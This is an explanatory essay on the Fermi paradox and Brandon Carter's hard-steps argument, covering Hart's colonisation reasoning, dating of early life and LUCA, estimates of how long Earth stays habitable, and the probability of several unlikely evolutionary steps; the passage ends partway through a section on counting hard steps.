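# The Fermi paradox and the late arrival of intelligence on Earth

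## What the Fermi paradox asks and how Earth's history bears on it

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between how quickly a civilisation could spread through the Milky Way and the fact that none seems to have done so. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, and a species travelling between stars at well below the speed of light could cross it in a small fraction of that time. A civilisation with a modest head start on ours should therefore have reached Earth long ago. One possible explanation is that planets very rarely produce intelligent life, so there is no one else. Earth's history may offer evidence on this, since intelligence took roughly four billion years to appear here and the planet will not stay habitable forever.

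### From Fermi's lunch to Hart's argument

The paradox takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in the summer of 1950. Fermi never published anything on the subject. Our knowledge of the conversation comes from *Where Is Everybody?* (Jones, 1985), for which Jones wrote to the three other physicists at the table and printed their replies. Edward Teller remembered that the question came unexpectedly and that everyone laughed, because they all understood at once that Fermi meant extraterrestrials. Herbert York remembered that Fermi went on to estimate the chances of Earth-like planets, of life, of humans and of lasting technology, and concluded that we ought to have had visitors many times over.

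Gray (2016) argues in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* that the name misrepresents Fermi, who doubted interstellar travel rather than the existence of aliens. Gray relies mainly on York's memory that Fermi went on to suggest reasons for the lack of visitors, namely that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last long enough. But York also told Jones that he was much hazier about these last remarks and that Jones should probably discount them. Gray's quotation from York starts after York's account of the calculations and stops before that caveat. It is therefore hard to say what Fermi believed, and the rest of York's account sounds much like the paradox.

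Gray's account of who turned the question into an argument is better supported. The phrase "Fermi's paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, two years after the astronomer Michael Hart published the reasoning that people now attach to it. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) started from the observation that no beings from space live on Earth now, and asked why.

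Suppose a species sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, and the colonies there eventually do the same. If nobody pauses between trips, the frontier moves outward at a tenth of light speed and passes through most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If each pause lasts about as long as a voyage, this takes 1.3 million years. The galaxy is old enough for that to have happened more than 7,000 times. Much slower ships would also have had enough time. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) allows slow ships 100 million years to cross the galaxy, which is still only a hundredth of the galaxy's age. The physicist Frank Tipler, who extended Hart's argument in 1980, calculated that self-replicating machines on present-day rockets could spread through the galaxy in under 300 million years.

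Hart then tried to rule out alternative explanations. To the objection that interstellar travel is infeasible, he answered that a fusion-powered ship would need to carry only about nine times its own weight in fuel. If aliens have not had time to get here, the first spacefaring species must have appeared after some 10 billion years and the second, ourselves, within about two million years of the first. Other explanations are that aliens came and left, do not care to travel, or destroy themselves. Hart replied that any such explanation has to hold for every species at every stage of its history, because a single exception would fill the galaxy.

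This last reply is central to the argument, and its force depends on how many civilisations there are. If 10,000 have arisen and something stops 99% of them from spreading, a hundred still spread. If only three have arisen, there is a 97% chance that the same obstacle stops all of them. Hart more or less concedes this, since he allows that one or two civilisations may have blown themselves up. His argument is therefore strong against a crowded galaxy but weak against one with a few other inhabitants. As Gray points out, it also assumes that the settlers would fill the galaxy quickly, include Earth among their worlds and maintain their settlements for millions or billions of years. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) re-examines Hart's case using four decades of later astrophysics and concludes, it seems rightly, that a galaxy with any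 spacefaring species would plausibly end up with one that spans it.

People often confuse Hart's argument, which concerns the absence of anyone here, with the "Great Silence", astronomers' term for the absence of radio signals from elsewhere. The silence is much weaker evidence because the searches have covered so little. By Gray's count, targeted surveys had listened to 800 stars across 2 gigahertz of spectrum, whereas the microwave frequencies that pass well through Earth's atmosphere run from 1 to 10 gigahertz and the useful range in space extends to 60. Coverage has since improved. Cooper (2026), in *Are aliens running out of places to hide?*, reports that astronomers may already have scanned millions more stars than they had thought, but that the millimetre and submillimetre bands remain almost entirely unexplored. The confusion affected policy in 1981, when the US senator William Proxmire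 cited Tipler in cutting off funding for NASA's radio search, though a lack of visitors is weak evidence about whether anyone is transmitting.

### Carter's clue

Hart admitted at the end that he did not know why we should be first, and hoped that biochemistry or planetary science would supply the reason. A possible reason came instead from Brandon Carter, an Australian-born theoretical physicist best known for his work on black holes and for coining the term "anthropic principle" in the 1970s. In its modest form, the principle is that our observations are biased, because we can only find ourselves where and when the conditions for our existence hold. Carter came to regret the name because it suggests that the principle applies only to humans, and thought "self-selection principle" might have been better.

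In May 1983 he applied it to evolution at a Royal Society discussion meeting in London, whose proceedings McCrea, Weinberg and Rees (1983) published as *The constants of physics*. It was an odd setting for a paper about biology, with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Steven Weinberg in the audience. In an interview for Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), the cosmologist Paul Davies remembered that Carter ran well over time and showed incomprehensible slides.

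In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) starts from the fact that intelligence appeared late in the limited time available for it to evolve on Earth. If intelligence usually evolved quickly on planets like ours, it should have appeared early here. If it usually takes far longer than a planet's star allows, then on the few planets where it does evolve, it should tend to appear late, as it did on Earth. Carter concludes that civilisations like ours are "likely to be exceedingly rare", even if planets as favourable as Earth are common.

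Carter's argument doesn't depend on interstellar travel or on what aliens might want, so someone who rejects all of Hart's assumptions about colonisation still has to address it. Likewise, rejecting Carter's argument doesn't answer Hart's.

### Who counts as intelligent

Discussions of alien life often use "sentient" for creatures with minds like ours, but philosophers use it for the capacity to feel, for instance to be in pain. Many animals may have that capacity. If fish do, sentience on Earth is hundreds of millions of years old. That date is not direct evidence about when minds like ours arise, because an animal can feel pain without being able to do science.

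The bias Carter describes affects only beings who can ask how long evolution took on their own planet. If a planet's animals feel pain and pleasure but none of them ask this, no one there will use its history as evidence for a theory. "Intelligent life" here therefore means beings who can ask how they arose and date their own planet's history. Humans are the only such beings, or "observers", on Earth.

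Mills and colleagues note that "intelligence" has no standard definition, and that Carter referred variously to the emergence of civilisation, of intelligent observers and of "what we recognize as intelligent life". Other writers have defined it as the ability to build radio telescopes. The choice of definition hardly matters for dating, because the first *Homo sapiens* and the first radio telescope are only a few hundred thousand years apart, less than a hundredth of one per cent of Earth's age. It matters more for Fermi's question, because a species could understand its own origins and never leave its home planet.

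### A mousetrap and some fishing

Carter's reasoning combines a few ideas from probability that are simple one at a time.

If marathon organisers close the course after six hours, a reporter at the finish line will meet only runners who finished in less than six. She would be wrong to conclude that six hours is enough for anybody, because her method of finding runners excluded the slower ones. An observation selection effect is a similar selection bias, which arises because nobody can report a situation that contains no observers.

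Carter's own illustration is a barn that is losing wheat. The farmer thinks mice and rats are equally likely to be the culprits, sets a trap, and catches a mouse. But he used a mousetrap, which could not have held a rat. Unless mice are very rare, the first animal caught would have been a mouse whichever species was eating the wheat, so he should still think the two equally likely.

He can put numbers on this. Call the odds he gives the two theories before he looks in the trap his prior odds. To get the odds afterwards, the posterior odds, he multiplies by the likelihood ratio (also called the Bayes factor), which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one theory than on the other:

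posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose he buys a trap that can hold either animal, and the first catch would be a mouse 90% of the time if mice are the main thieves and 30% of the time if rats are. Catching a mouse first is three times as likely if mice are the main thieves, so his prior odds of 1:1 become 3:1, a 75% probability for mice. If his prior odds for mice had been 1:9, the same catch would have raised them to 3:9, a 25% probability. With the mousetrap, both probabilities are close to 100%, so their ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change.

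One theory holds that life is common on habitable planets, and another that it is very rare. Carter argued that the existence of life on Earth doesn't favor either theory. Anyone able to consider this evidence lives on a planet with life, whichever theory is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Finding life on a second planet, picked at random, would favor the theory that life is common, because nothing guarantees that we would find it there.

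The remaining idea is the waiting time. An event has a constant rate when its chance of happening in the next hour is the same however long you have already waited. Fishing is roughly like this. If the fish in a pond bite at a steady rate of one every two hours, the expected waiting time is two hours, the inverse of the rate. The chance of a bite within a time t, when the expected waiting time is T, is

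P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

which gives 63% for the first two hours. An angler who has sat there for two hours without a bite should still expect to wait two more, since the fish do not owe him anything.

The expected waiting time can be much longer than the time available. If the angler spends the same two-hour afternoon at a pond where a fish bites on average once every 200 hours, his chance of a catch is about 1%. If 100,000 anglers try ponds like this one, about a thousand will catch a fish, all within two hours. A lucky angler who knew only about his own afternoon would think fish bite at least a hundred times more often than they do.

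Carter treated evolution in much the same way, giving each innovation on the way to intelligence a chance per unit of time. He thought the expected wait for eyes must be short compared with Earth's age, because even a crude light detector is useful almost everywhere. Wings have evolved in only a few lineages, so their expected wait is longer. Freely turning wheels, as far as he knew, have never evolved, and their expected wait may be far longer than the age of the planet. He used chances because natural selection favors whatever helps now, under changing conditions, regardless of any distant result. One of the main points his critics dispute is whether these chances stay constant as the planet changes.

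### What has to come before what

Judging Carter's inference requires three dates: when life began, when intelligence arrived, and when Earth will stop being fit for it. Estimating the rates, and so how rare intelligence is, requires both these dates and a model of how late an observer should expect to turn up. People also disagree about whether our own existence is evidence of anything. *Where is everybody?* (Claude, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic's AI model Claude, puts the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way at 73% if our existence proves nothing, and at 54% if each of us should reason like a person drawn at random from all civilisations. No other assumption in the analysis changes the result as much.

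The report then checks the model's assumptions against evidence from Earth. Mills and colleagues suspect that intelligence came late because it had to wait for the right environment, especially enough oxygen. If so, its lateness is little evidence that it is rare. The report also considers species that have had a very long time to become intelligent and have not. It ends with other stars, Fermi's question, and what the economist Robin Hanson calls the Great Filter, which is whatever keeps dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space.

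## Dating the start of life, the arrival of intelligence and the end of Earth's habitable time

Whether intelligence arrived late on Earth depends on when life began and when the planet will stop being habitable. Estimates of when life began differ by about half a billion years. Estimates of when habitability will end have ranged from 100 million to 5 billion years from now, so the estimate of how late humans arrived depends mostly on which end date is used.

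### When Earth became habitable

Earth's habitable window cannot have opened before about 4.51 billion years ago, when a body the size of Mars struck the young planet and the Moon formed. The collision would have killed anything living there. The earliest sign of better conditions comes from zircons, small, durable crystals that outlast the rocks in which they grew. Uranium inside a zircon decays into lead at a known rate, so geologists can date the crystal. The oxygen in some of the oldest zircons suggests that they grew from rock that liquid water had altered. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, uses this evidence to date the start of the window to 4.404 billion years ago, with an uncertainty of 8 million years.

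That small uncertainty applies only to the age of the crystals. The date when Earth became habitable is much less certain, and Kipping concedes that a sudden switch from uninhabitable to habitable is too simple. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) places the formation of the oceans anywhere from 4.4 to 4.2 billion years ago. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) estimates that water could have flowed 4.5 billion years ago if the planet cooled quickly after the collision, or about 4.3 billion years ago if it cooled slowly.

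The habitable window may have started much later if asteroids kept sterilising the surface until about 3.9 billion years ago, during the Late Heavy Bombardment, which geologists inferred from craters on the Moon. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, note that others have since questioned how intense the bombardment was, how long it lasted and whether it happened at all. Most people who work on Carter's argument therefore start the window at 4.4 billion years ago. Starting it at 3.9 billion would change estimates of how quickly life began, but would lower the share of the window that has already passed by only two or three percentage points.

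### When life began

The oldest trace of life gives only a latest possible date for when life began, and older traces are more disputed. In 2020 Kipping called 3.465-billion-year-old microfossils from Western Australia the earliest direct and undisputed evidence of life. Rocks in south-west Greenland that are 3.7 billion years old contain one- to four-centimetre-high structures that look like stromatolites, which are layered mounds built by mats of microbes. Kipping did not count these as undisputed in 2020, but accepted them as the earliest fossils in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025).

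Older evidence is chemical. A zircon 4.1 billion years old contains specks of carbon with unusually little carbon-13, the heavier of carbon's two stable forms. Living cells take up the lighter form more readily, so this carbon may once have been part of something alive. Other chemistry can mimic the effect, and the source of the carbon remains controversial. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, warns more generally that researchers have to allow for non-biological influences on the chemical signals of early microbes.

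The oldest widely discussed date for life is an estimate of when the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) lived, rather than the age of a rock. Every living thing uses the same genetic code and much of the same machinery for making proteins, which is strong evidence that everything alive descends from one ancestral population, LUCA. It was not the first living thing, and other lineages that have since died out probably lived alongside it, but life must have begun by the time LUCA lived. Moody and colleagues put LUCA at about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion.

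A molecular clock estimates when two lineages split from the differences between their genes. Suppose the versions of a gene in two animals differ in 10 places, and fossils show that the animals' ancestors split 50 million years ago. If changes accumulate at a steady rate, two animals whose versions differ in 40 places split about 200 million years ago. Real genes change at different speeds in different lineages, so researchers now let the rate vary and calibrate the clock with as many dated fossils as they can.

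LUCA is particularly hard to date because it sits at the base of the family tree. All the fossils lie on the branches above it, errors build up on the way down, and nothing below it helps to fix the rate of genetic change. Moody and colleagues got round this by using genes that had been duplicated before LUCA lived. A cell accidentally copied a gene, and its descendants kept both copies, A and B, which slowly became different. LUCA inherited both and passed them on to the two groups that descend from it, the bacteria and the archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but form a separate branch of life).

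A family tree of all the A and B copies of the gene in living things starts at the duplication that produced them. LUCA, the last universal common ancestor, comes later and appears twice, once where the A copies divide between bacteria and archaea and once where the B copies do. Both points mark the same moment, so the model has to give them the same age. Later splits also appear on both sides, so one fossil can constrain dates in two places. Researchers call this use of matching splits cross-bracing.

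Moody and colleagues dated LUCA, the last universal common ancestor, with a molecular clock based on five pairs of genes and calibrated with 13 dated events. The oldest date they allowed for LUCA was the Moon-forming collision. The youngest was 2.95 billion years ago, the age of South African rocks whose chemistry suggests that oxygen-producing microbes already existed. Under two different assumptions about how rates of genetic change vary, they estimated that LUCA lived 4.18 to 4.33 billion or 4.09 to 4.32 billion years ago. Their composite estimate spans 3.94 to 4.52 billion years ago.

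No dated event narrows LUCA's age within the range of 2.95 to 4.51 billion years. The figure of 4.2 billion comes from the model's estimate of how fast genes were changing in a period with almost no fossils to check it against. *Challenges in Assembling the Dated Tree of Life* describes the same problem with molecular clocks for such early life, which need fossils of single-celled life more than a billion years old when only a few exist. In Quanta Magazine's *All Life on Earth Today Descended From a Single Cell. Meet LUCA*, the microbiologist Patrick Forterre doubts that anyone can infer the pace of evolution in LUCA's day, and thinks Earth needed longer to cool before LUCA could have lived.

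The method may also give dates that are too early for two of the five gene pairs, which code for aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases, enzymes that attach amino acids to the molecules that carry them during protein-making. Standard clocks assume that proteins have always used the same 20 amino acids, though early life probably used fewer. In *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets*, Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025) built a clock that lets the set grow from 19 to 20, and found that standard clocks make these enzymes' early splits look too old. The error applies most directly to the gene duplications, which happened before LUCA, so it is unclear how far it shifts LUCA's own date. Moody and colleagues also got compatible dates from single genes and when they left out each gene in turn, so the two suspect pairs are unlikely to fully explain LUCA's early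 date.

Many biologists are uneasy about how little time this date leaves for early evolution. In the reconstruction by Moody and colleagues, LUCA already had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria. Goldman and Becerra (2024), in *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, calculate that life would have had only 100 to 200 million years to get from its origin to that point. Either early evolution was very fast, or the molecular clock gives dates that are too old. The secure date for life is about 3.5 billion years ago and the contested ones go back as far as 4.2 billion, so it is sensible to do any calculation with both. The choice mainly affects estimates of how easily life starts, because the arrival of intelligence has a much firmer date.

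### When intelligence arrived

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues date the first *Homo sapiens* to 200,000 years ago and the earliest artwork to around 80,000 years ago, so choosing either of these or the first radio as the arrival of intelligence hardly changes the date. Even counting from the first hominids, the wider family of upright apes, moves it by only several million years, roughly a tenth of one per cent of a 5.3-billion-year window. Kipping concluded in 2020 that such choices have a negligible effect and set the date to the present.

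In 2025 Kipping tested his calculation with an extreme case, in which a civilisation arose and disappeared in the Cambrian period, 535 million years ago, without leaving a mark that geologists would notice. This would put the arrival of intelligence much earlier, but there is no evidence that such a civilisation existed.

The date would also be about half a billion years earlier if the question were when animals began to feel. Fossils don't preserve feelings, so the answer depends on which living animals can feel and how far back they inherited the ability. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* reports that the arthropods, the group containing insects and crabs, go back about 550 million years. If the first arthropods could feel, feeling arrived 73% of the way through a 5.3-billion-year window, which is noticeably less late than the 83% for humans. But Carter's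 argument concerns observers, so the human date is the right one for it.

### How a brighter Sun could end plant life

As the Sun fuses hydrogen, its core grows denser and fusion speeds up, so the Sun slowly brightens. It will be about 9% brighter in a billion years and 20% brighter in two. Earth will become uninhabitable for plants, and then for the animals that eat them, well before the Sun swells into a red giant some 5 billion years from now.

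Whether plants starve or overheat depends on a natural thermostat. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which warms the planet. Rain dissolves some of the gas, becomes slightly acidic and breaks down silicate rocks, a process called weathering. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where organisms build them into shells. The shells settle on the seafloor, and plate movement eventually drags them into the mantle, where heat drives out the carbon dioxide and volcanoes release it again.

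Weathering speeds up in a warmer climate, so if the Sun brightens, rocks consume carbon dioxide faster than volcanoes supply it. The gas becomes scarcer and the greenhouse effect weakens until supply and consumption balance again. This limits the warming, but plants need carbon dioxide to grow. Most plants use C3 photosynthesis, which fails, on the traditional estimate, below about 150 parts per million, compared with roughly 400 in the models' present-day atmosphere. Maize, sugar cane and many grasses use C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates the gas inside the leaf and works down to about 10 parts per million or less. Below that level, nearly all land plants starve.

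If weathering responds only weakly to warmth, carbon dioxide stays high and plants avoid starvation, but the temperature climbs until the heat kills them. Anything that delays starvation tends to bring fatal heat sooner, and vice versa.

### From 5 billion years to 0.9, and back up to 1.8

In 1983, Carter compared the time evolution took with the lifetime of the Sun, about 10 billion years, rather than with the time Earth would stay habitable. That left roughly 5 billion years still to come, though Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the figure in use at the time as 4 billion. *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* notes that Sagan and Mullen had already predicted that a runaway greenhouse, in which heat and water vapour reinforce each other, would occur in 3 to 4.5 billion years.

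The estimate fell sharply in 1982, when James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield calculated that carbon dioxide would drop to the C3 limit in only 100 million years, which they took as the end of the biosphere. In 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting allowed for C4 plants and calculated that plants would starve in 0.9 billion years and that heat would become fatal in about 1.5 billion. For the next three decades most estimates fell between 0.5 and 1.3 billion years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the later models reused the 1992 figure for how weathering responds to temperature.

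Graham and colleagues questioned that figure. They describe weathering with the equation

W / W₀ = e^((T − T₀)/Tₑ) × (p / p₀)^β

where W is the rate of weathering, T the global temperature and p the carbon dioxide in the soil, and the zeros mark their pre-industrial values. Tₑ is the warming that multiplies weathering by 2.7, so a small Tₑ means a strong response to temperature. The exponent β measures the response to carbon dioxide.

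Over long periods weathering has to match what the volcanoes release. If volcanic output stays the same, W / W₀ stays at 1, and the equation rearranges to

p / p₀ = e^(−(T − T₀)/(β × Tₑ))

If a future Earth were 10°C warmer than before industry, the 1992 values of 13.7°C for Tₑ and 0.25 for β, whose product is 3.4°C, would require carbon dioxide in the soil to fall to about a nineteenth of its pre-industrial level. Graham and colleagues prefer 31°C and 0.41, whose product is 12.7°C, from a study that fitted both numbers to evidence about past climates. With these values, soil carbon dioxide would have to fall only to a little under half its pre-industrial level. In their model, plants die from lack of carbon dioxide if the product is below 7.3°C and from heat if it is above.

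The plants also slow the decline. Their roots release carbon dioxide into the soil, which speeds up weathering, so weathering slows as the plants thin out. In the model, atmospheric carbon dioxide stops falling about 1.1 billion years from now and then rises for a time.

Graham and colleagues also changed both of the limits at which plants die. They lowered the minimum carbon dioxide from 10 parts per million to 2.9, which by itself extends the 1992 estimate from 0.9 to 1.3 billion years. They raised the highest survivable temperature from 50°C to 65°C, based on a grass that grows in geothermal soil. It has survived weeks of ten-hour exposures to 65°C around its roots, but only when it hosts a particular fungus infected with a particular virus. That is a generous basis for a limit on all land plants. The full set of changes gives an estimate of about 1.8 billion years, and 1.86 at most, while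 keeping the 50°C limit gives about 1.6 billion.

Two later studies have tested the longer estimate. Graham and colleagues had left out the weathering of seafloor rock by seawater. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, found that if this weathering responds strongly to temperature, it shortens the estimate by about 0.3 billion years, and plants again die from a lack of carbon dioxide. They then let volcanic output fluctuate at random in that less favourable case. Within 0.8 billion years, 0.6% of simulated biospheres died with small fluctuations and 84% died with the largest. For fluctuations consistent with reconstructions of the past billion years, they say only that the chance of plants lasting less than a billion years is below 50%, which is a weaker claim than their title suggests.

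Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, replaced the simple climate model with a three-dimensional one that represents clouds, winds and ice. They found that simpler models tend to exaggerate the warming from a brighter Sun. Instead of modelling weathering, they calculated the two extreme cases, one in which carbon dioxide stays at today's level and one in which it falls just enough to hold the temperature steady.

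Where heat limits plants, they last another 1.68 billion years if they tolerate up to 50°C and 1.87 billion if they tolerate up to 65°C. Where a lack of carbon dioxide limits them, they last 1.35 billion years if they need 10 parts per million, 1.64 billion if they need 2.9, and 1.84 billion if cacti and some water plants can manage on 1 part per million. Haqq-Misra and Wolf call the threshold of 1 part per million tentative because no one has tested it in the laboratory.

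A different three-dimensional model, from 2013, had the runaway greenhouse starting in only 1.1 billion years, which would make Earth uninhabitable before either limit applied. About 1.8 billion years is therefore best treated as close to the upper end of what current models support. One billion years is still defensible if weathering responds strongly to temperature, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge one recent study of clays that suggests it does.

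### Oxygen and the wrong kind of habitable

All of these limits concern plants, but animals also need the oxygen that photosynthesis produces. In *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, Ozaki and Reinhard (2021) ran a combined model of climate and chemistry many times with varying inputs. On average, oxygen stayed above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years and then dropped sharply, most probably before Earth had lost much of its water. No mammal could breathe air with 1% of today's oxygen, so mammals would die out somewhat sooner.

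Ozaki and Reinhard also assumed that weathering responds more strongly to temperature than Graham and colleagues think likely. If plants last longer than Ozaki and Reinhard forecast, oxygen probably will too, but their result is still a reason not to assume that animals will survive as long as the last plants.

The window should end once Earth can support only microbes, because intelligence could no longer evolve after that. Single-celled life might survive near the poles and on high ground for up to another 2.8 billion years, and astrobiologists often call a planet "habitable" in that sense, but counting that time would put the share of the window already used at 61% and make humans look earlier than they are. The window should still start with microbes, because the evolution that led to us began with them. Kipping (2025) suggests that it may end even before plants die out, because a civilisation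 might not be able to arise in a biosphere that is already failing.

If Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years and has 0.9 billion left, humans arrived 83% of the way through its habitable time (4.4 / (4.4 + 0.9)). Carter's figure put their arrival slightly before the midpoint, so even with recent estimates that extend the habitable time, intelligence appears to have arrived later in it than he thought.

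| Time left (billion years) | What ends the window | Share used if Earth became habitable 4.4 billion years ago | Share used if 3.9 billion years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Plants starve (Caldeira and Kasting) | 83% | 81% |
| 1.1 | Oxygen runs out (Ozaki and Reinhard) | 80% | 78% |
| 1.8 | Plants overheat (Graham and colleagues) | 71% | 68% |
| 5 | The Sun's own lifetime (Carter) | 47% | 44% |

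## Working out how late an observer should expect to arrive

If Earth has 0.9 billion habitable years left, humans appeared 83% of the way through its habitable time. Whether that is later than we should expect depends on how long intelligence usually takes to evolve, which nobody can calculate from biology. Carter avoided this problem by asking how that unknown time compares with how long a star can keep a planet habitable.

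### Fast, matched and slow evolution

The time intelligence typically takes to evolve might be much shorter than its star's lifetime, about the same, or much longer. Carter tested each possibility against the observation that humans appeared not long before the middle of the Sun's lifetime.

Carter rejected fast evolution because it would have put observers on a much younger Earth. If the whole of evolution is treated as a single event with an expected waiting time of 1 billion years, the chance of still waiting after 4.4 billion years is e^(−4.4), or about 1.2%. If the expected wait is 100 million years, the chance falls to about one in 10 billion billion.

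These figures assume that intelligence could have evolved at any point in those 4.4 billion years. Carter saw no obvious reason for a long delay. Mills and colleagues reply that one is obvious from Earth's history, because the air held too little oxygen for humans until about 400 million years ago. If intelligence had to wait for enough oxygen, it could have evolved quickly after that and still have arrived late.

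Carter's case against matched evolution is weaker. He argued that evolution is slow because living things are complex, while stars burn slowly because gravity is weak, so it would be a coincidence if the two took about the same time. He therefore set this possibility aside in advance, to be considered only if evidence ruled out the other two.

How unlikely the coincidence is depends on which expected times we thought possible beforehand. Suppose someone thinks the expected time could be anywhere from a million to a billion billion years, and gives every factor of ten the same probability. That range covers twelve factors of ten, and matched evolution takes up about one of them, so its prior probability is about 8%. If the range runs only from 100 million to 100 billion years, the probability is about a third.

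Our arrival date does little to change these probabilities. If the expected time for observers to evolve equals the length of the habitable window, 63% of planets like Earth produce observers before the window closes. Those observers are about 0.7 times as likely to arrive around 83% of the way through the window as observers on planets where evolution is usually far too slow. The likelihood ratio in favour of slow evolution is therefore only about 1.4, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. If someone doesn't find it implausible that the two timescales are similar, the dates give them no strong reason to reject that hypothesis, on which intelligence would be common.

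That leaves slow evolution, which Carter accepted. Most planets then never produce observers, and those that do are exceptions where evolution went unusually fast. If evolving observers takes only a single unlikely event, their arrival times on these planets are spread evenly through the window. Similarly, if 100,000 anglers each spend two hours at a pond where a fish bites every 200 hours on average, about 250 catch a fish in each half-hour, so a successful angler is as likely to have caught it in the first half-hour as in the last. A single unlikely event therefore explains why we did not arrive in the first 1% of the window, but it gives no reason to expect an arrival near the end.

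### Why several hard steps make the last one late

Carter's model predicts a late arrival because it assumes that intelligence requires several unlikely events in sequence. Each of these events, called hard steps, has an expected waiting time longer than the habitable window. Evolution also needs many easier steps, but the model leaves them out because they would almost certainly happen in the time available.

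Let T be the length of the window and τ the expected waiting time for one step. As in the fishing example, the chance that the step happens within a time t is 1 − e^(−t/τ). When t is much shorter than τ, this is almost exactly t/τ. For example, if t is a hundredth of τ, the exact chance is 0.995% and the approximation gives 1%.

If there are n hard steps, all of them have to happen, so we multiply their chances:

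P(all n steps done by time t) ≈ tⁿ / (τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

If the steps must happen in a particular order, we also divide by the number of possible orders, because only one of them counts. We are interested only in planets where the steps did finish before the window closed. To find how they are spread over time, we divide the chance of finishing by time t by the chance of finishing by time T:

P(done by t, given done by T) = (t/T)ⁿ

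The waiting times and the number of orders cancel. Only an eighth of the planets that ever produce observers do so in the first half of the window if there are three hard steps, and only one in 32 if there are five.

That formula gives the cumulative chance, meaning the chance that the last step has happened by a given time. The average arrival date requires the density, which is the chance of finishing at about that time:

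density at t = n tⁿ⁻¹ / Tⁿ

This has the power n − 1, and it gives an average arrival of

average arrival = n/(n + 1) × T

Mistakenly using tⁿ instead of tⁿ⁻¹ as the density lowers the estimated number of steps by one. It puts the average arrival at (n + 1)/(n + 2) of the window, so we would infer about four hard steps from our 83% instead of about five.

If n darts land at random on a line of length T, they cut it into n + 1 pieces, each with an average length of T/(n + 1) because nothing favours one piece over another. On planets where all the hard steps succeed, the steps are spread through time like the darts, so the waits between steps and the time left after the last one all have the same average length.

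### Three locks and one hour

A burglar has an hour to open three locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. Each lock takes 10 hours on average. Only about one burglar in 6,500 opens all three in time, and those who do spend an average of about 15 minutes on each lock and have about 15 minutes left at the end.

If each lock typically takes 1,000 hours, only one burglar in 6 billion succeeds, but the successful ones still spend an average of 15 minutes on each lock and have 15 minutes left. These averages also hold if one lock typically takes 10 hours and another 1,000. Over a single hour, a hard lock is about as likely to open in one minute as in any other, so for successful burglars, every way of dividing the hour between the three locks and the spare time is about equally likely. Making a hard lock harder therefore reduces the number of successful burglars without changing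 how they spend the hour.

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) gives an example with five locks that typically take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours to open. Burglars who open all five within an hour average about 35 seconds on the easiest lock, 4.5 minutes on the next, and 12 minutes on the 1-hour lock. They average a little over 14 minutes on each of the two hardest locks and have, on average, a little over 14 minutes left.

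In successful attempts, the 100-hour lock therefore takes no longer than the 10-hour lock, and even the lock whose typical time equals the whole hour takes nearly as long. Similarly, the time an evolutionary step took on Earth shows whether the step was easy but not how hard it was. It is also hard to tell from the dates whether most planets would complete a step or almost none would.

Individual burglars vary a lot around these averages. With three hard locks, 23% of successful burglars finish with less than five minutes to spare, and 12.5% finish with more than half an hour. A single planet is like a single burglar, so we should not expect its history to match the averages closely.

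### What happens if the chances are not constant

The burglar's chance of opening a lock is the same in every minute, but the chance of an evolutionary step may change over time. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, doubted that a more realistic model with changing rates would be worth the trouble, because random scatter would hide the improvement.

The mathematician David Aldous has shown that part of the result still holds under some changes to the model. According to Hanson's *New Hard Steps Results* on Overcoming Bias, the gaps between steps still share one distribution if the chance of a step starts near zero and grows in proportion to the time spent waiting for it, or if evolution can take many branching paths. Aldous nevertheless warned against relying too much on simple models.

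The prediction for the time left over depends more on the model's assumptions than the prediction of equal gaps does. If the chance of each step grows in proportion to the time spent waiting for it, the gaps stay equal on average, but the time left over averages only half a gap. A planet with about five times as much time behind it as ahead of it would then have needed two or three hard steps instead of five.

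The result also changes if a catastrophe can undo a step. Snyder-Beattie and a colleague add this to the model in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. Suppose a disaster wipes out the newest innovation about every 100 million years. On the planets that succeed, the next step must usually have come before the next disaster. Hard steps can therefore come close together, and someone who assumed equal gaps would miscount them.

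All of these versions measure a step's chances from when the previous step finished. If the chances depend instead on the state of the planet, such as how much oxygen is in the air, the steps need not be evenly spaced.

### How many hard steps the dates suggest

On average, n gaps fill the time up to our arrival, and one more gap of the same length remains. Graham and colleagues use this to estimate the number of steps by division:

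n ≈ time elapsed / time remaining

If Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years, the answer depends almost entirely on when the window closes. The table's right-hand column gives the largest number of steps for which at least 5% of successful planets would finish as early in the window as Earth did.

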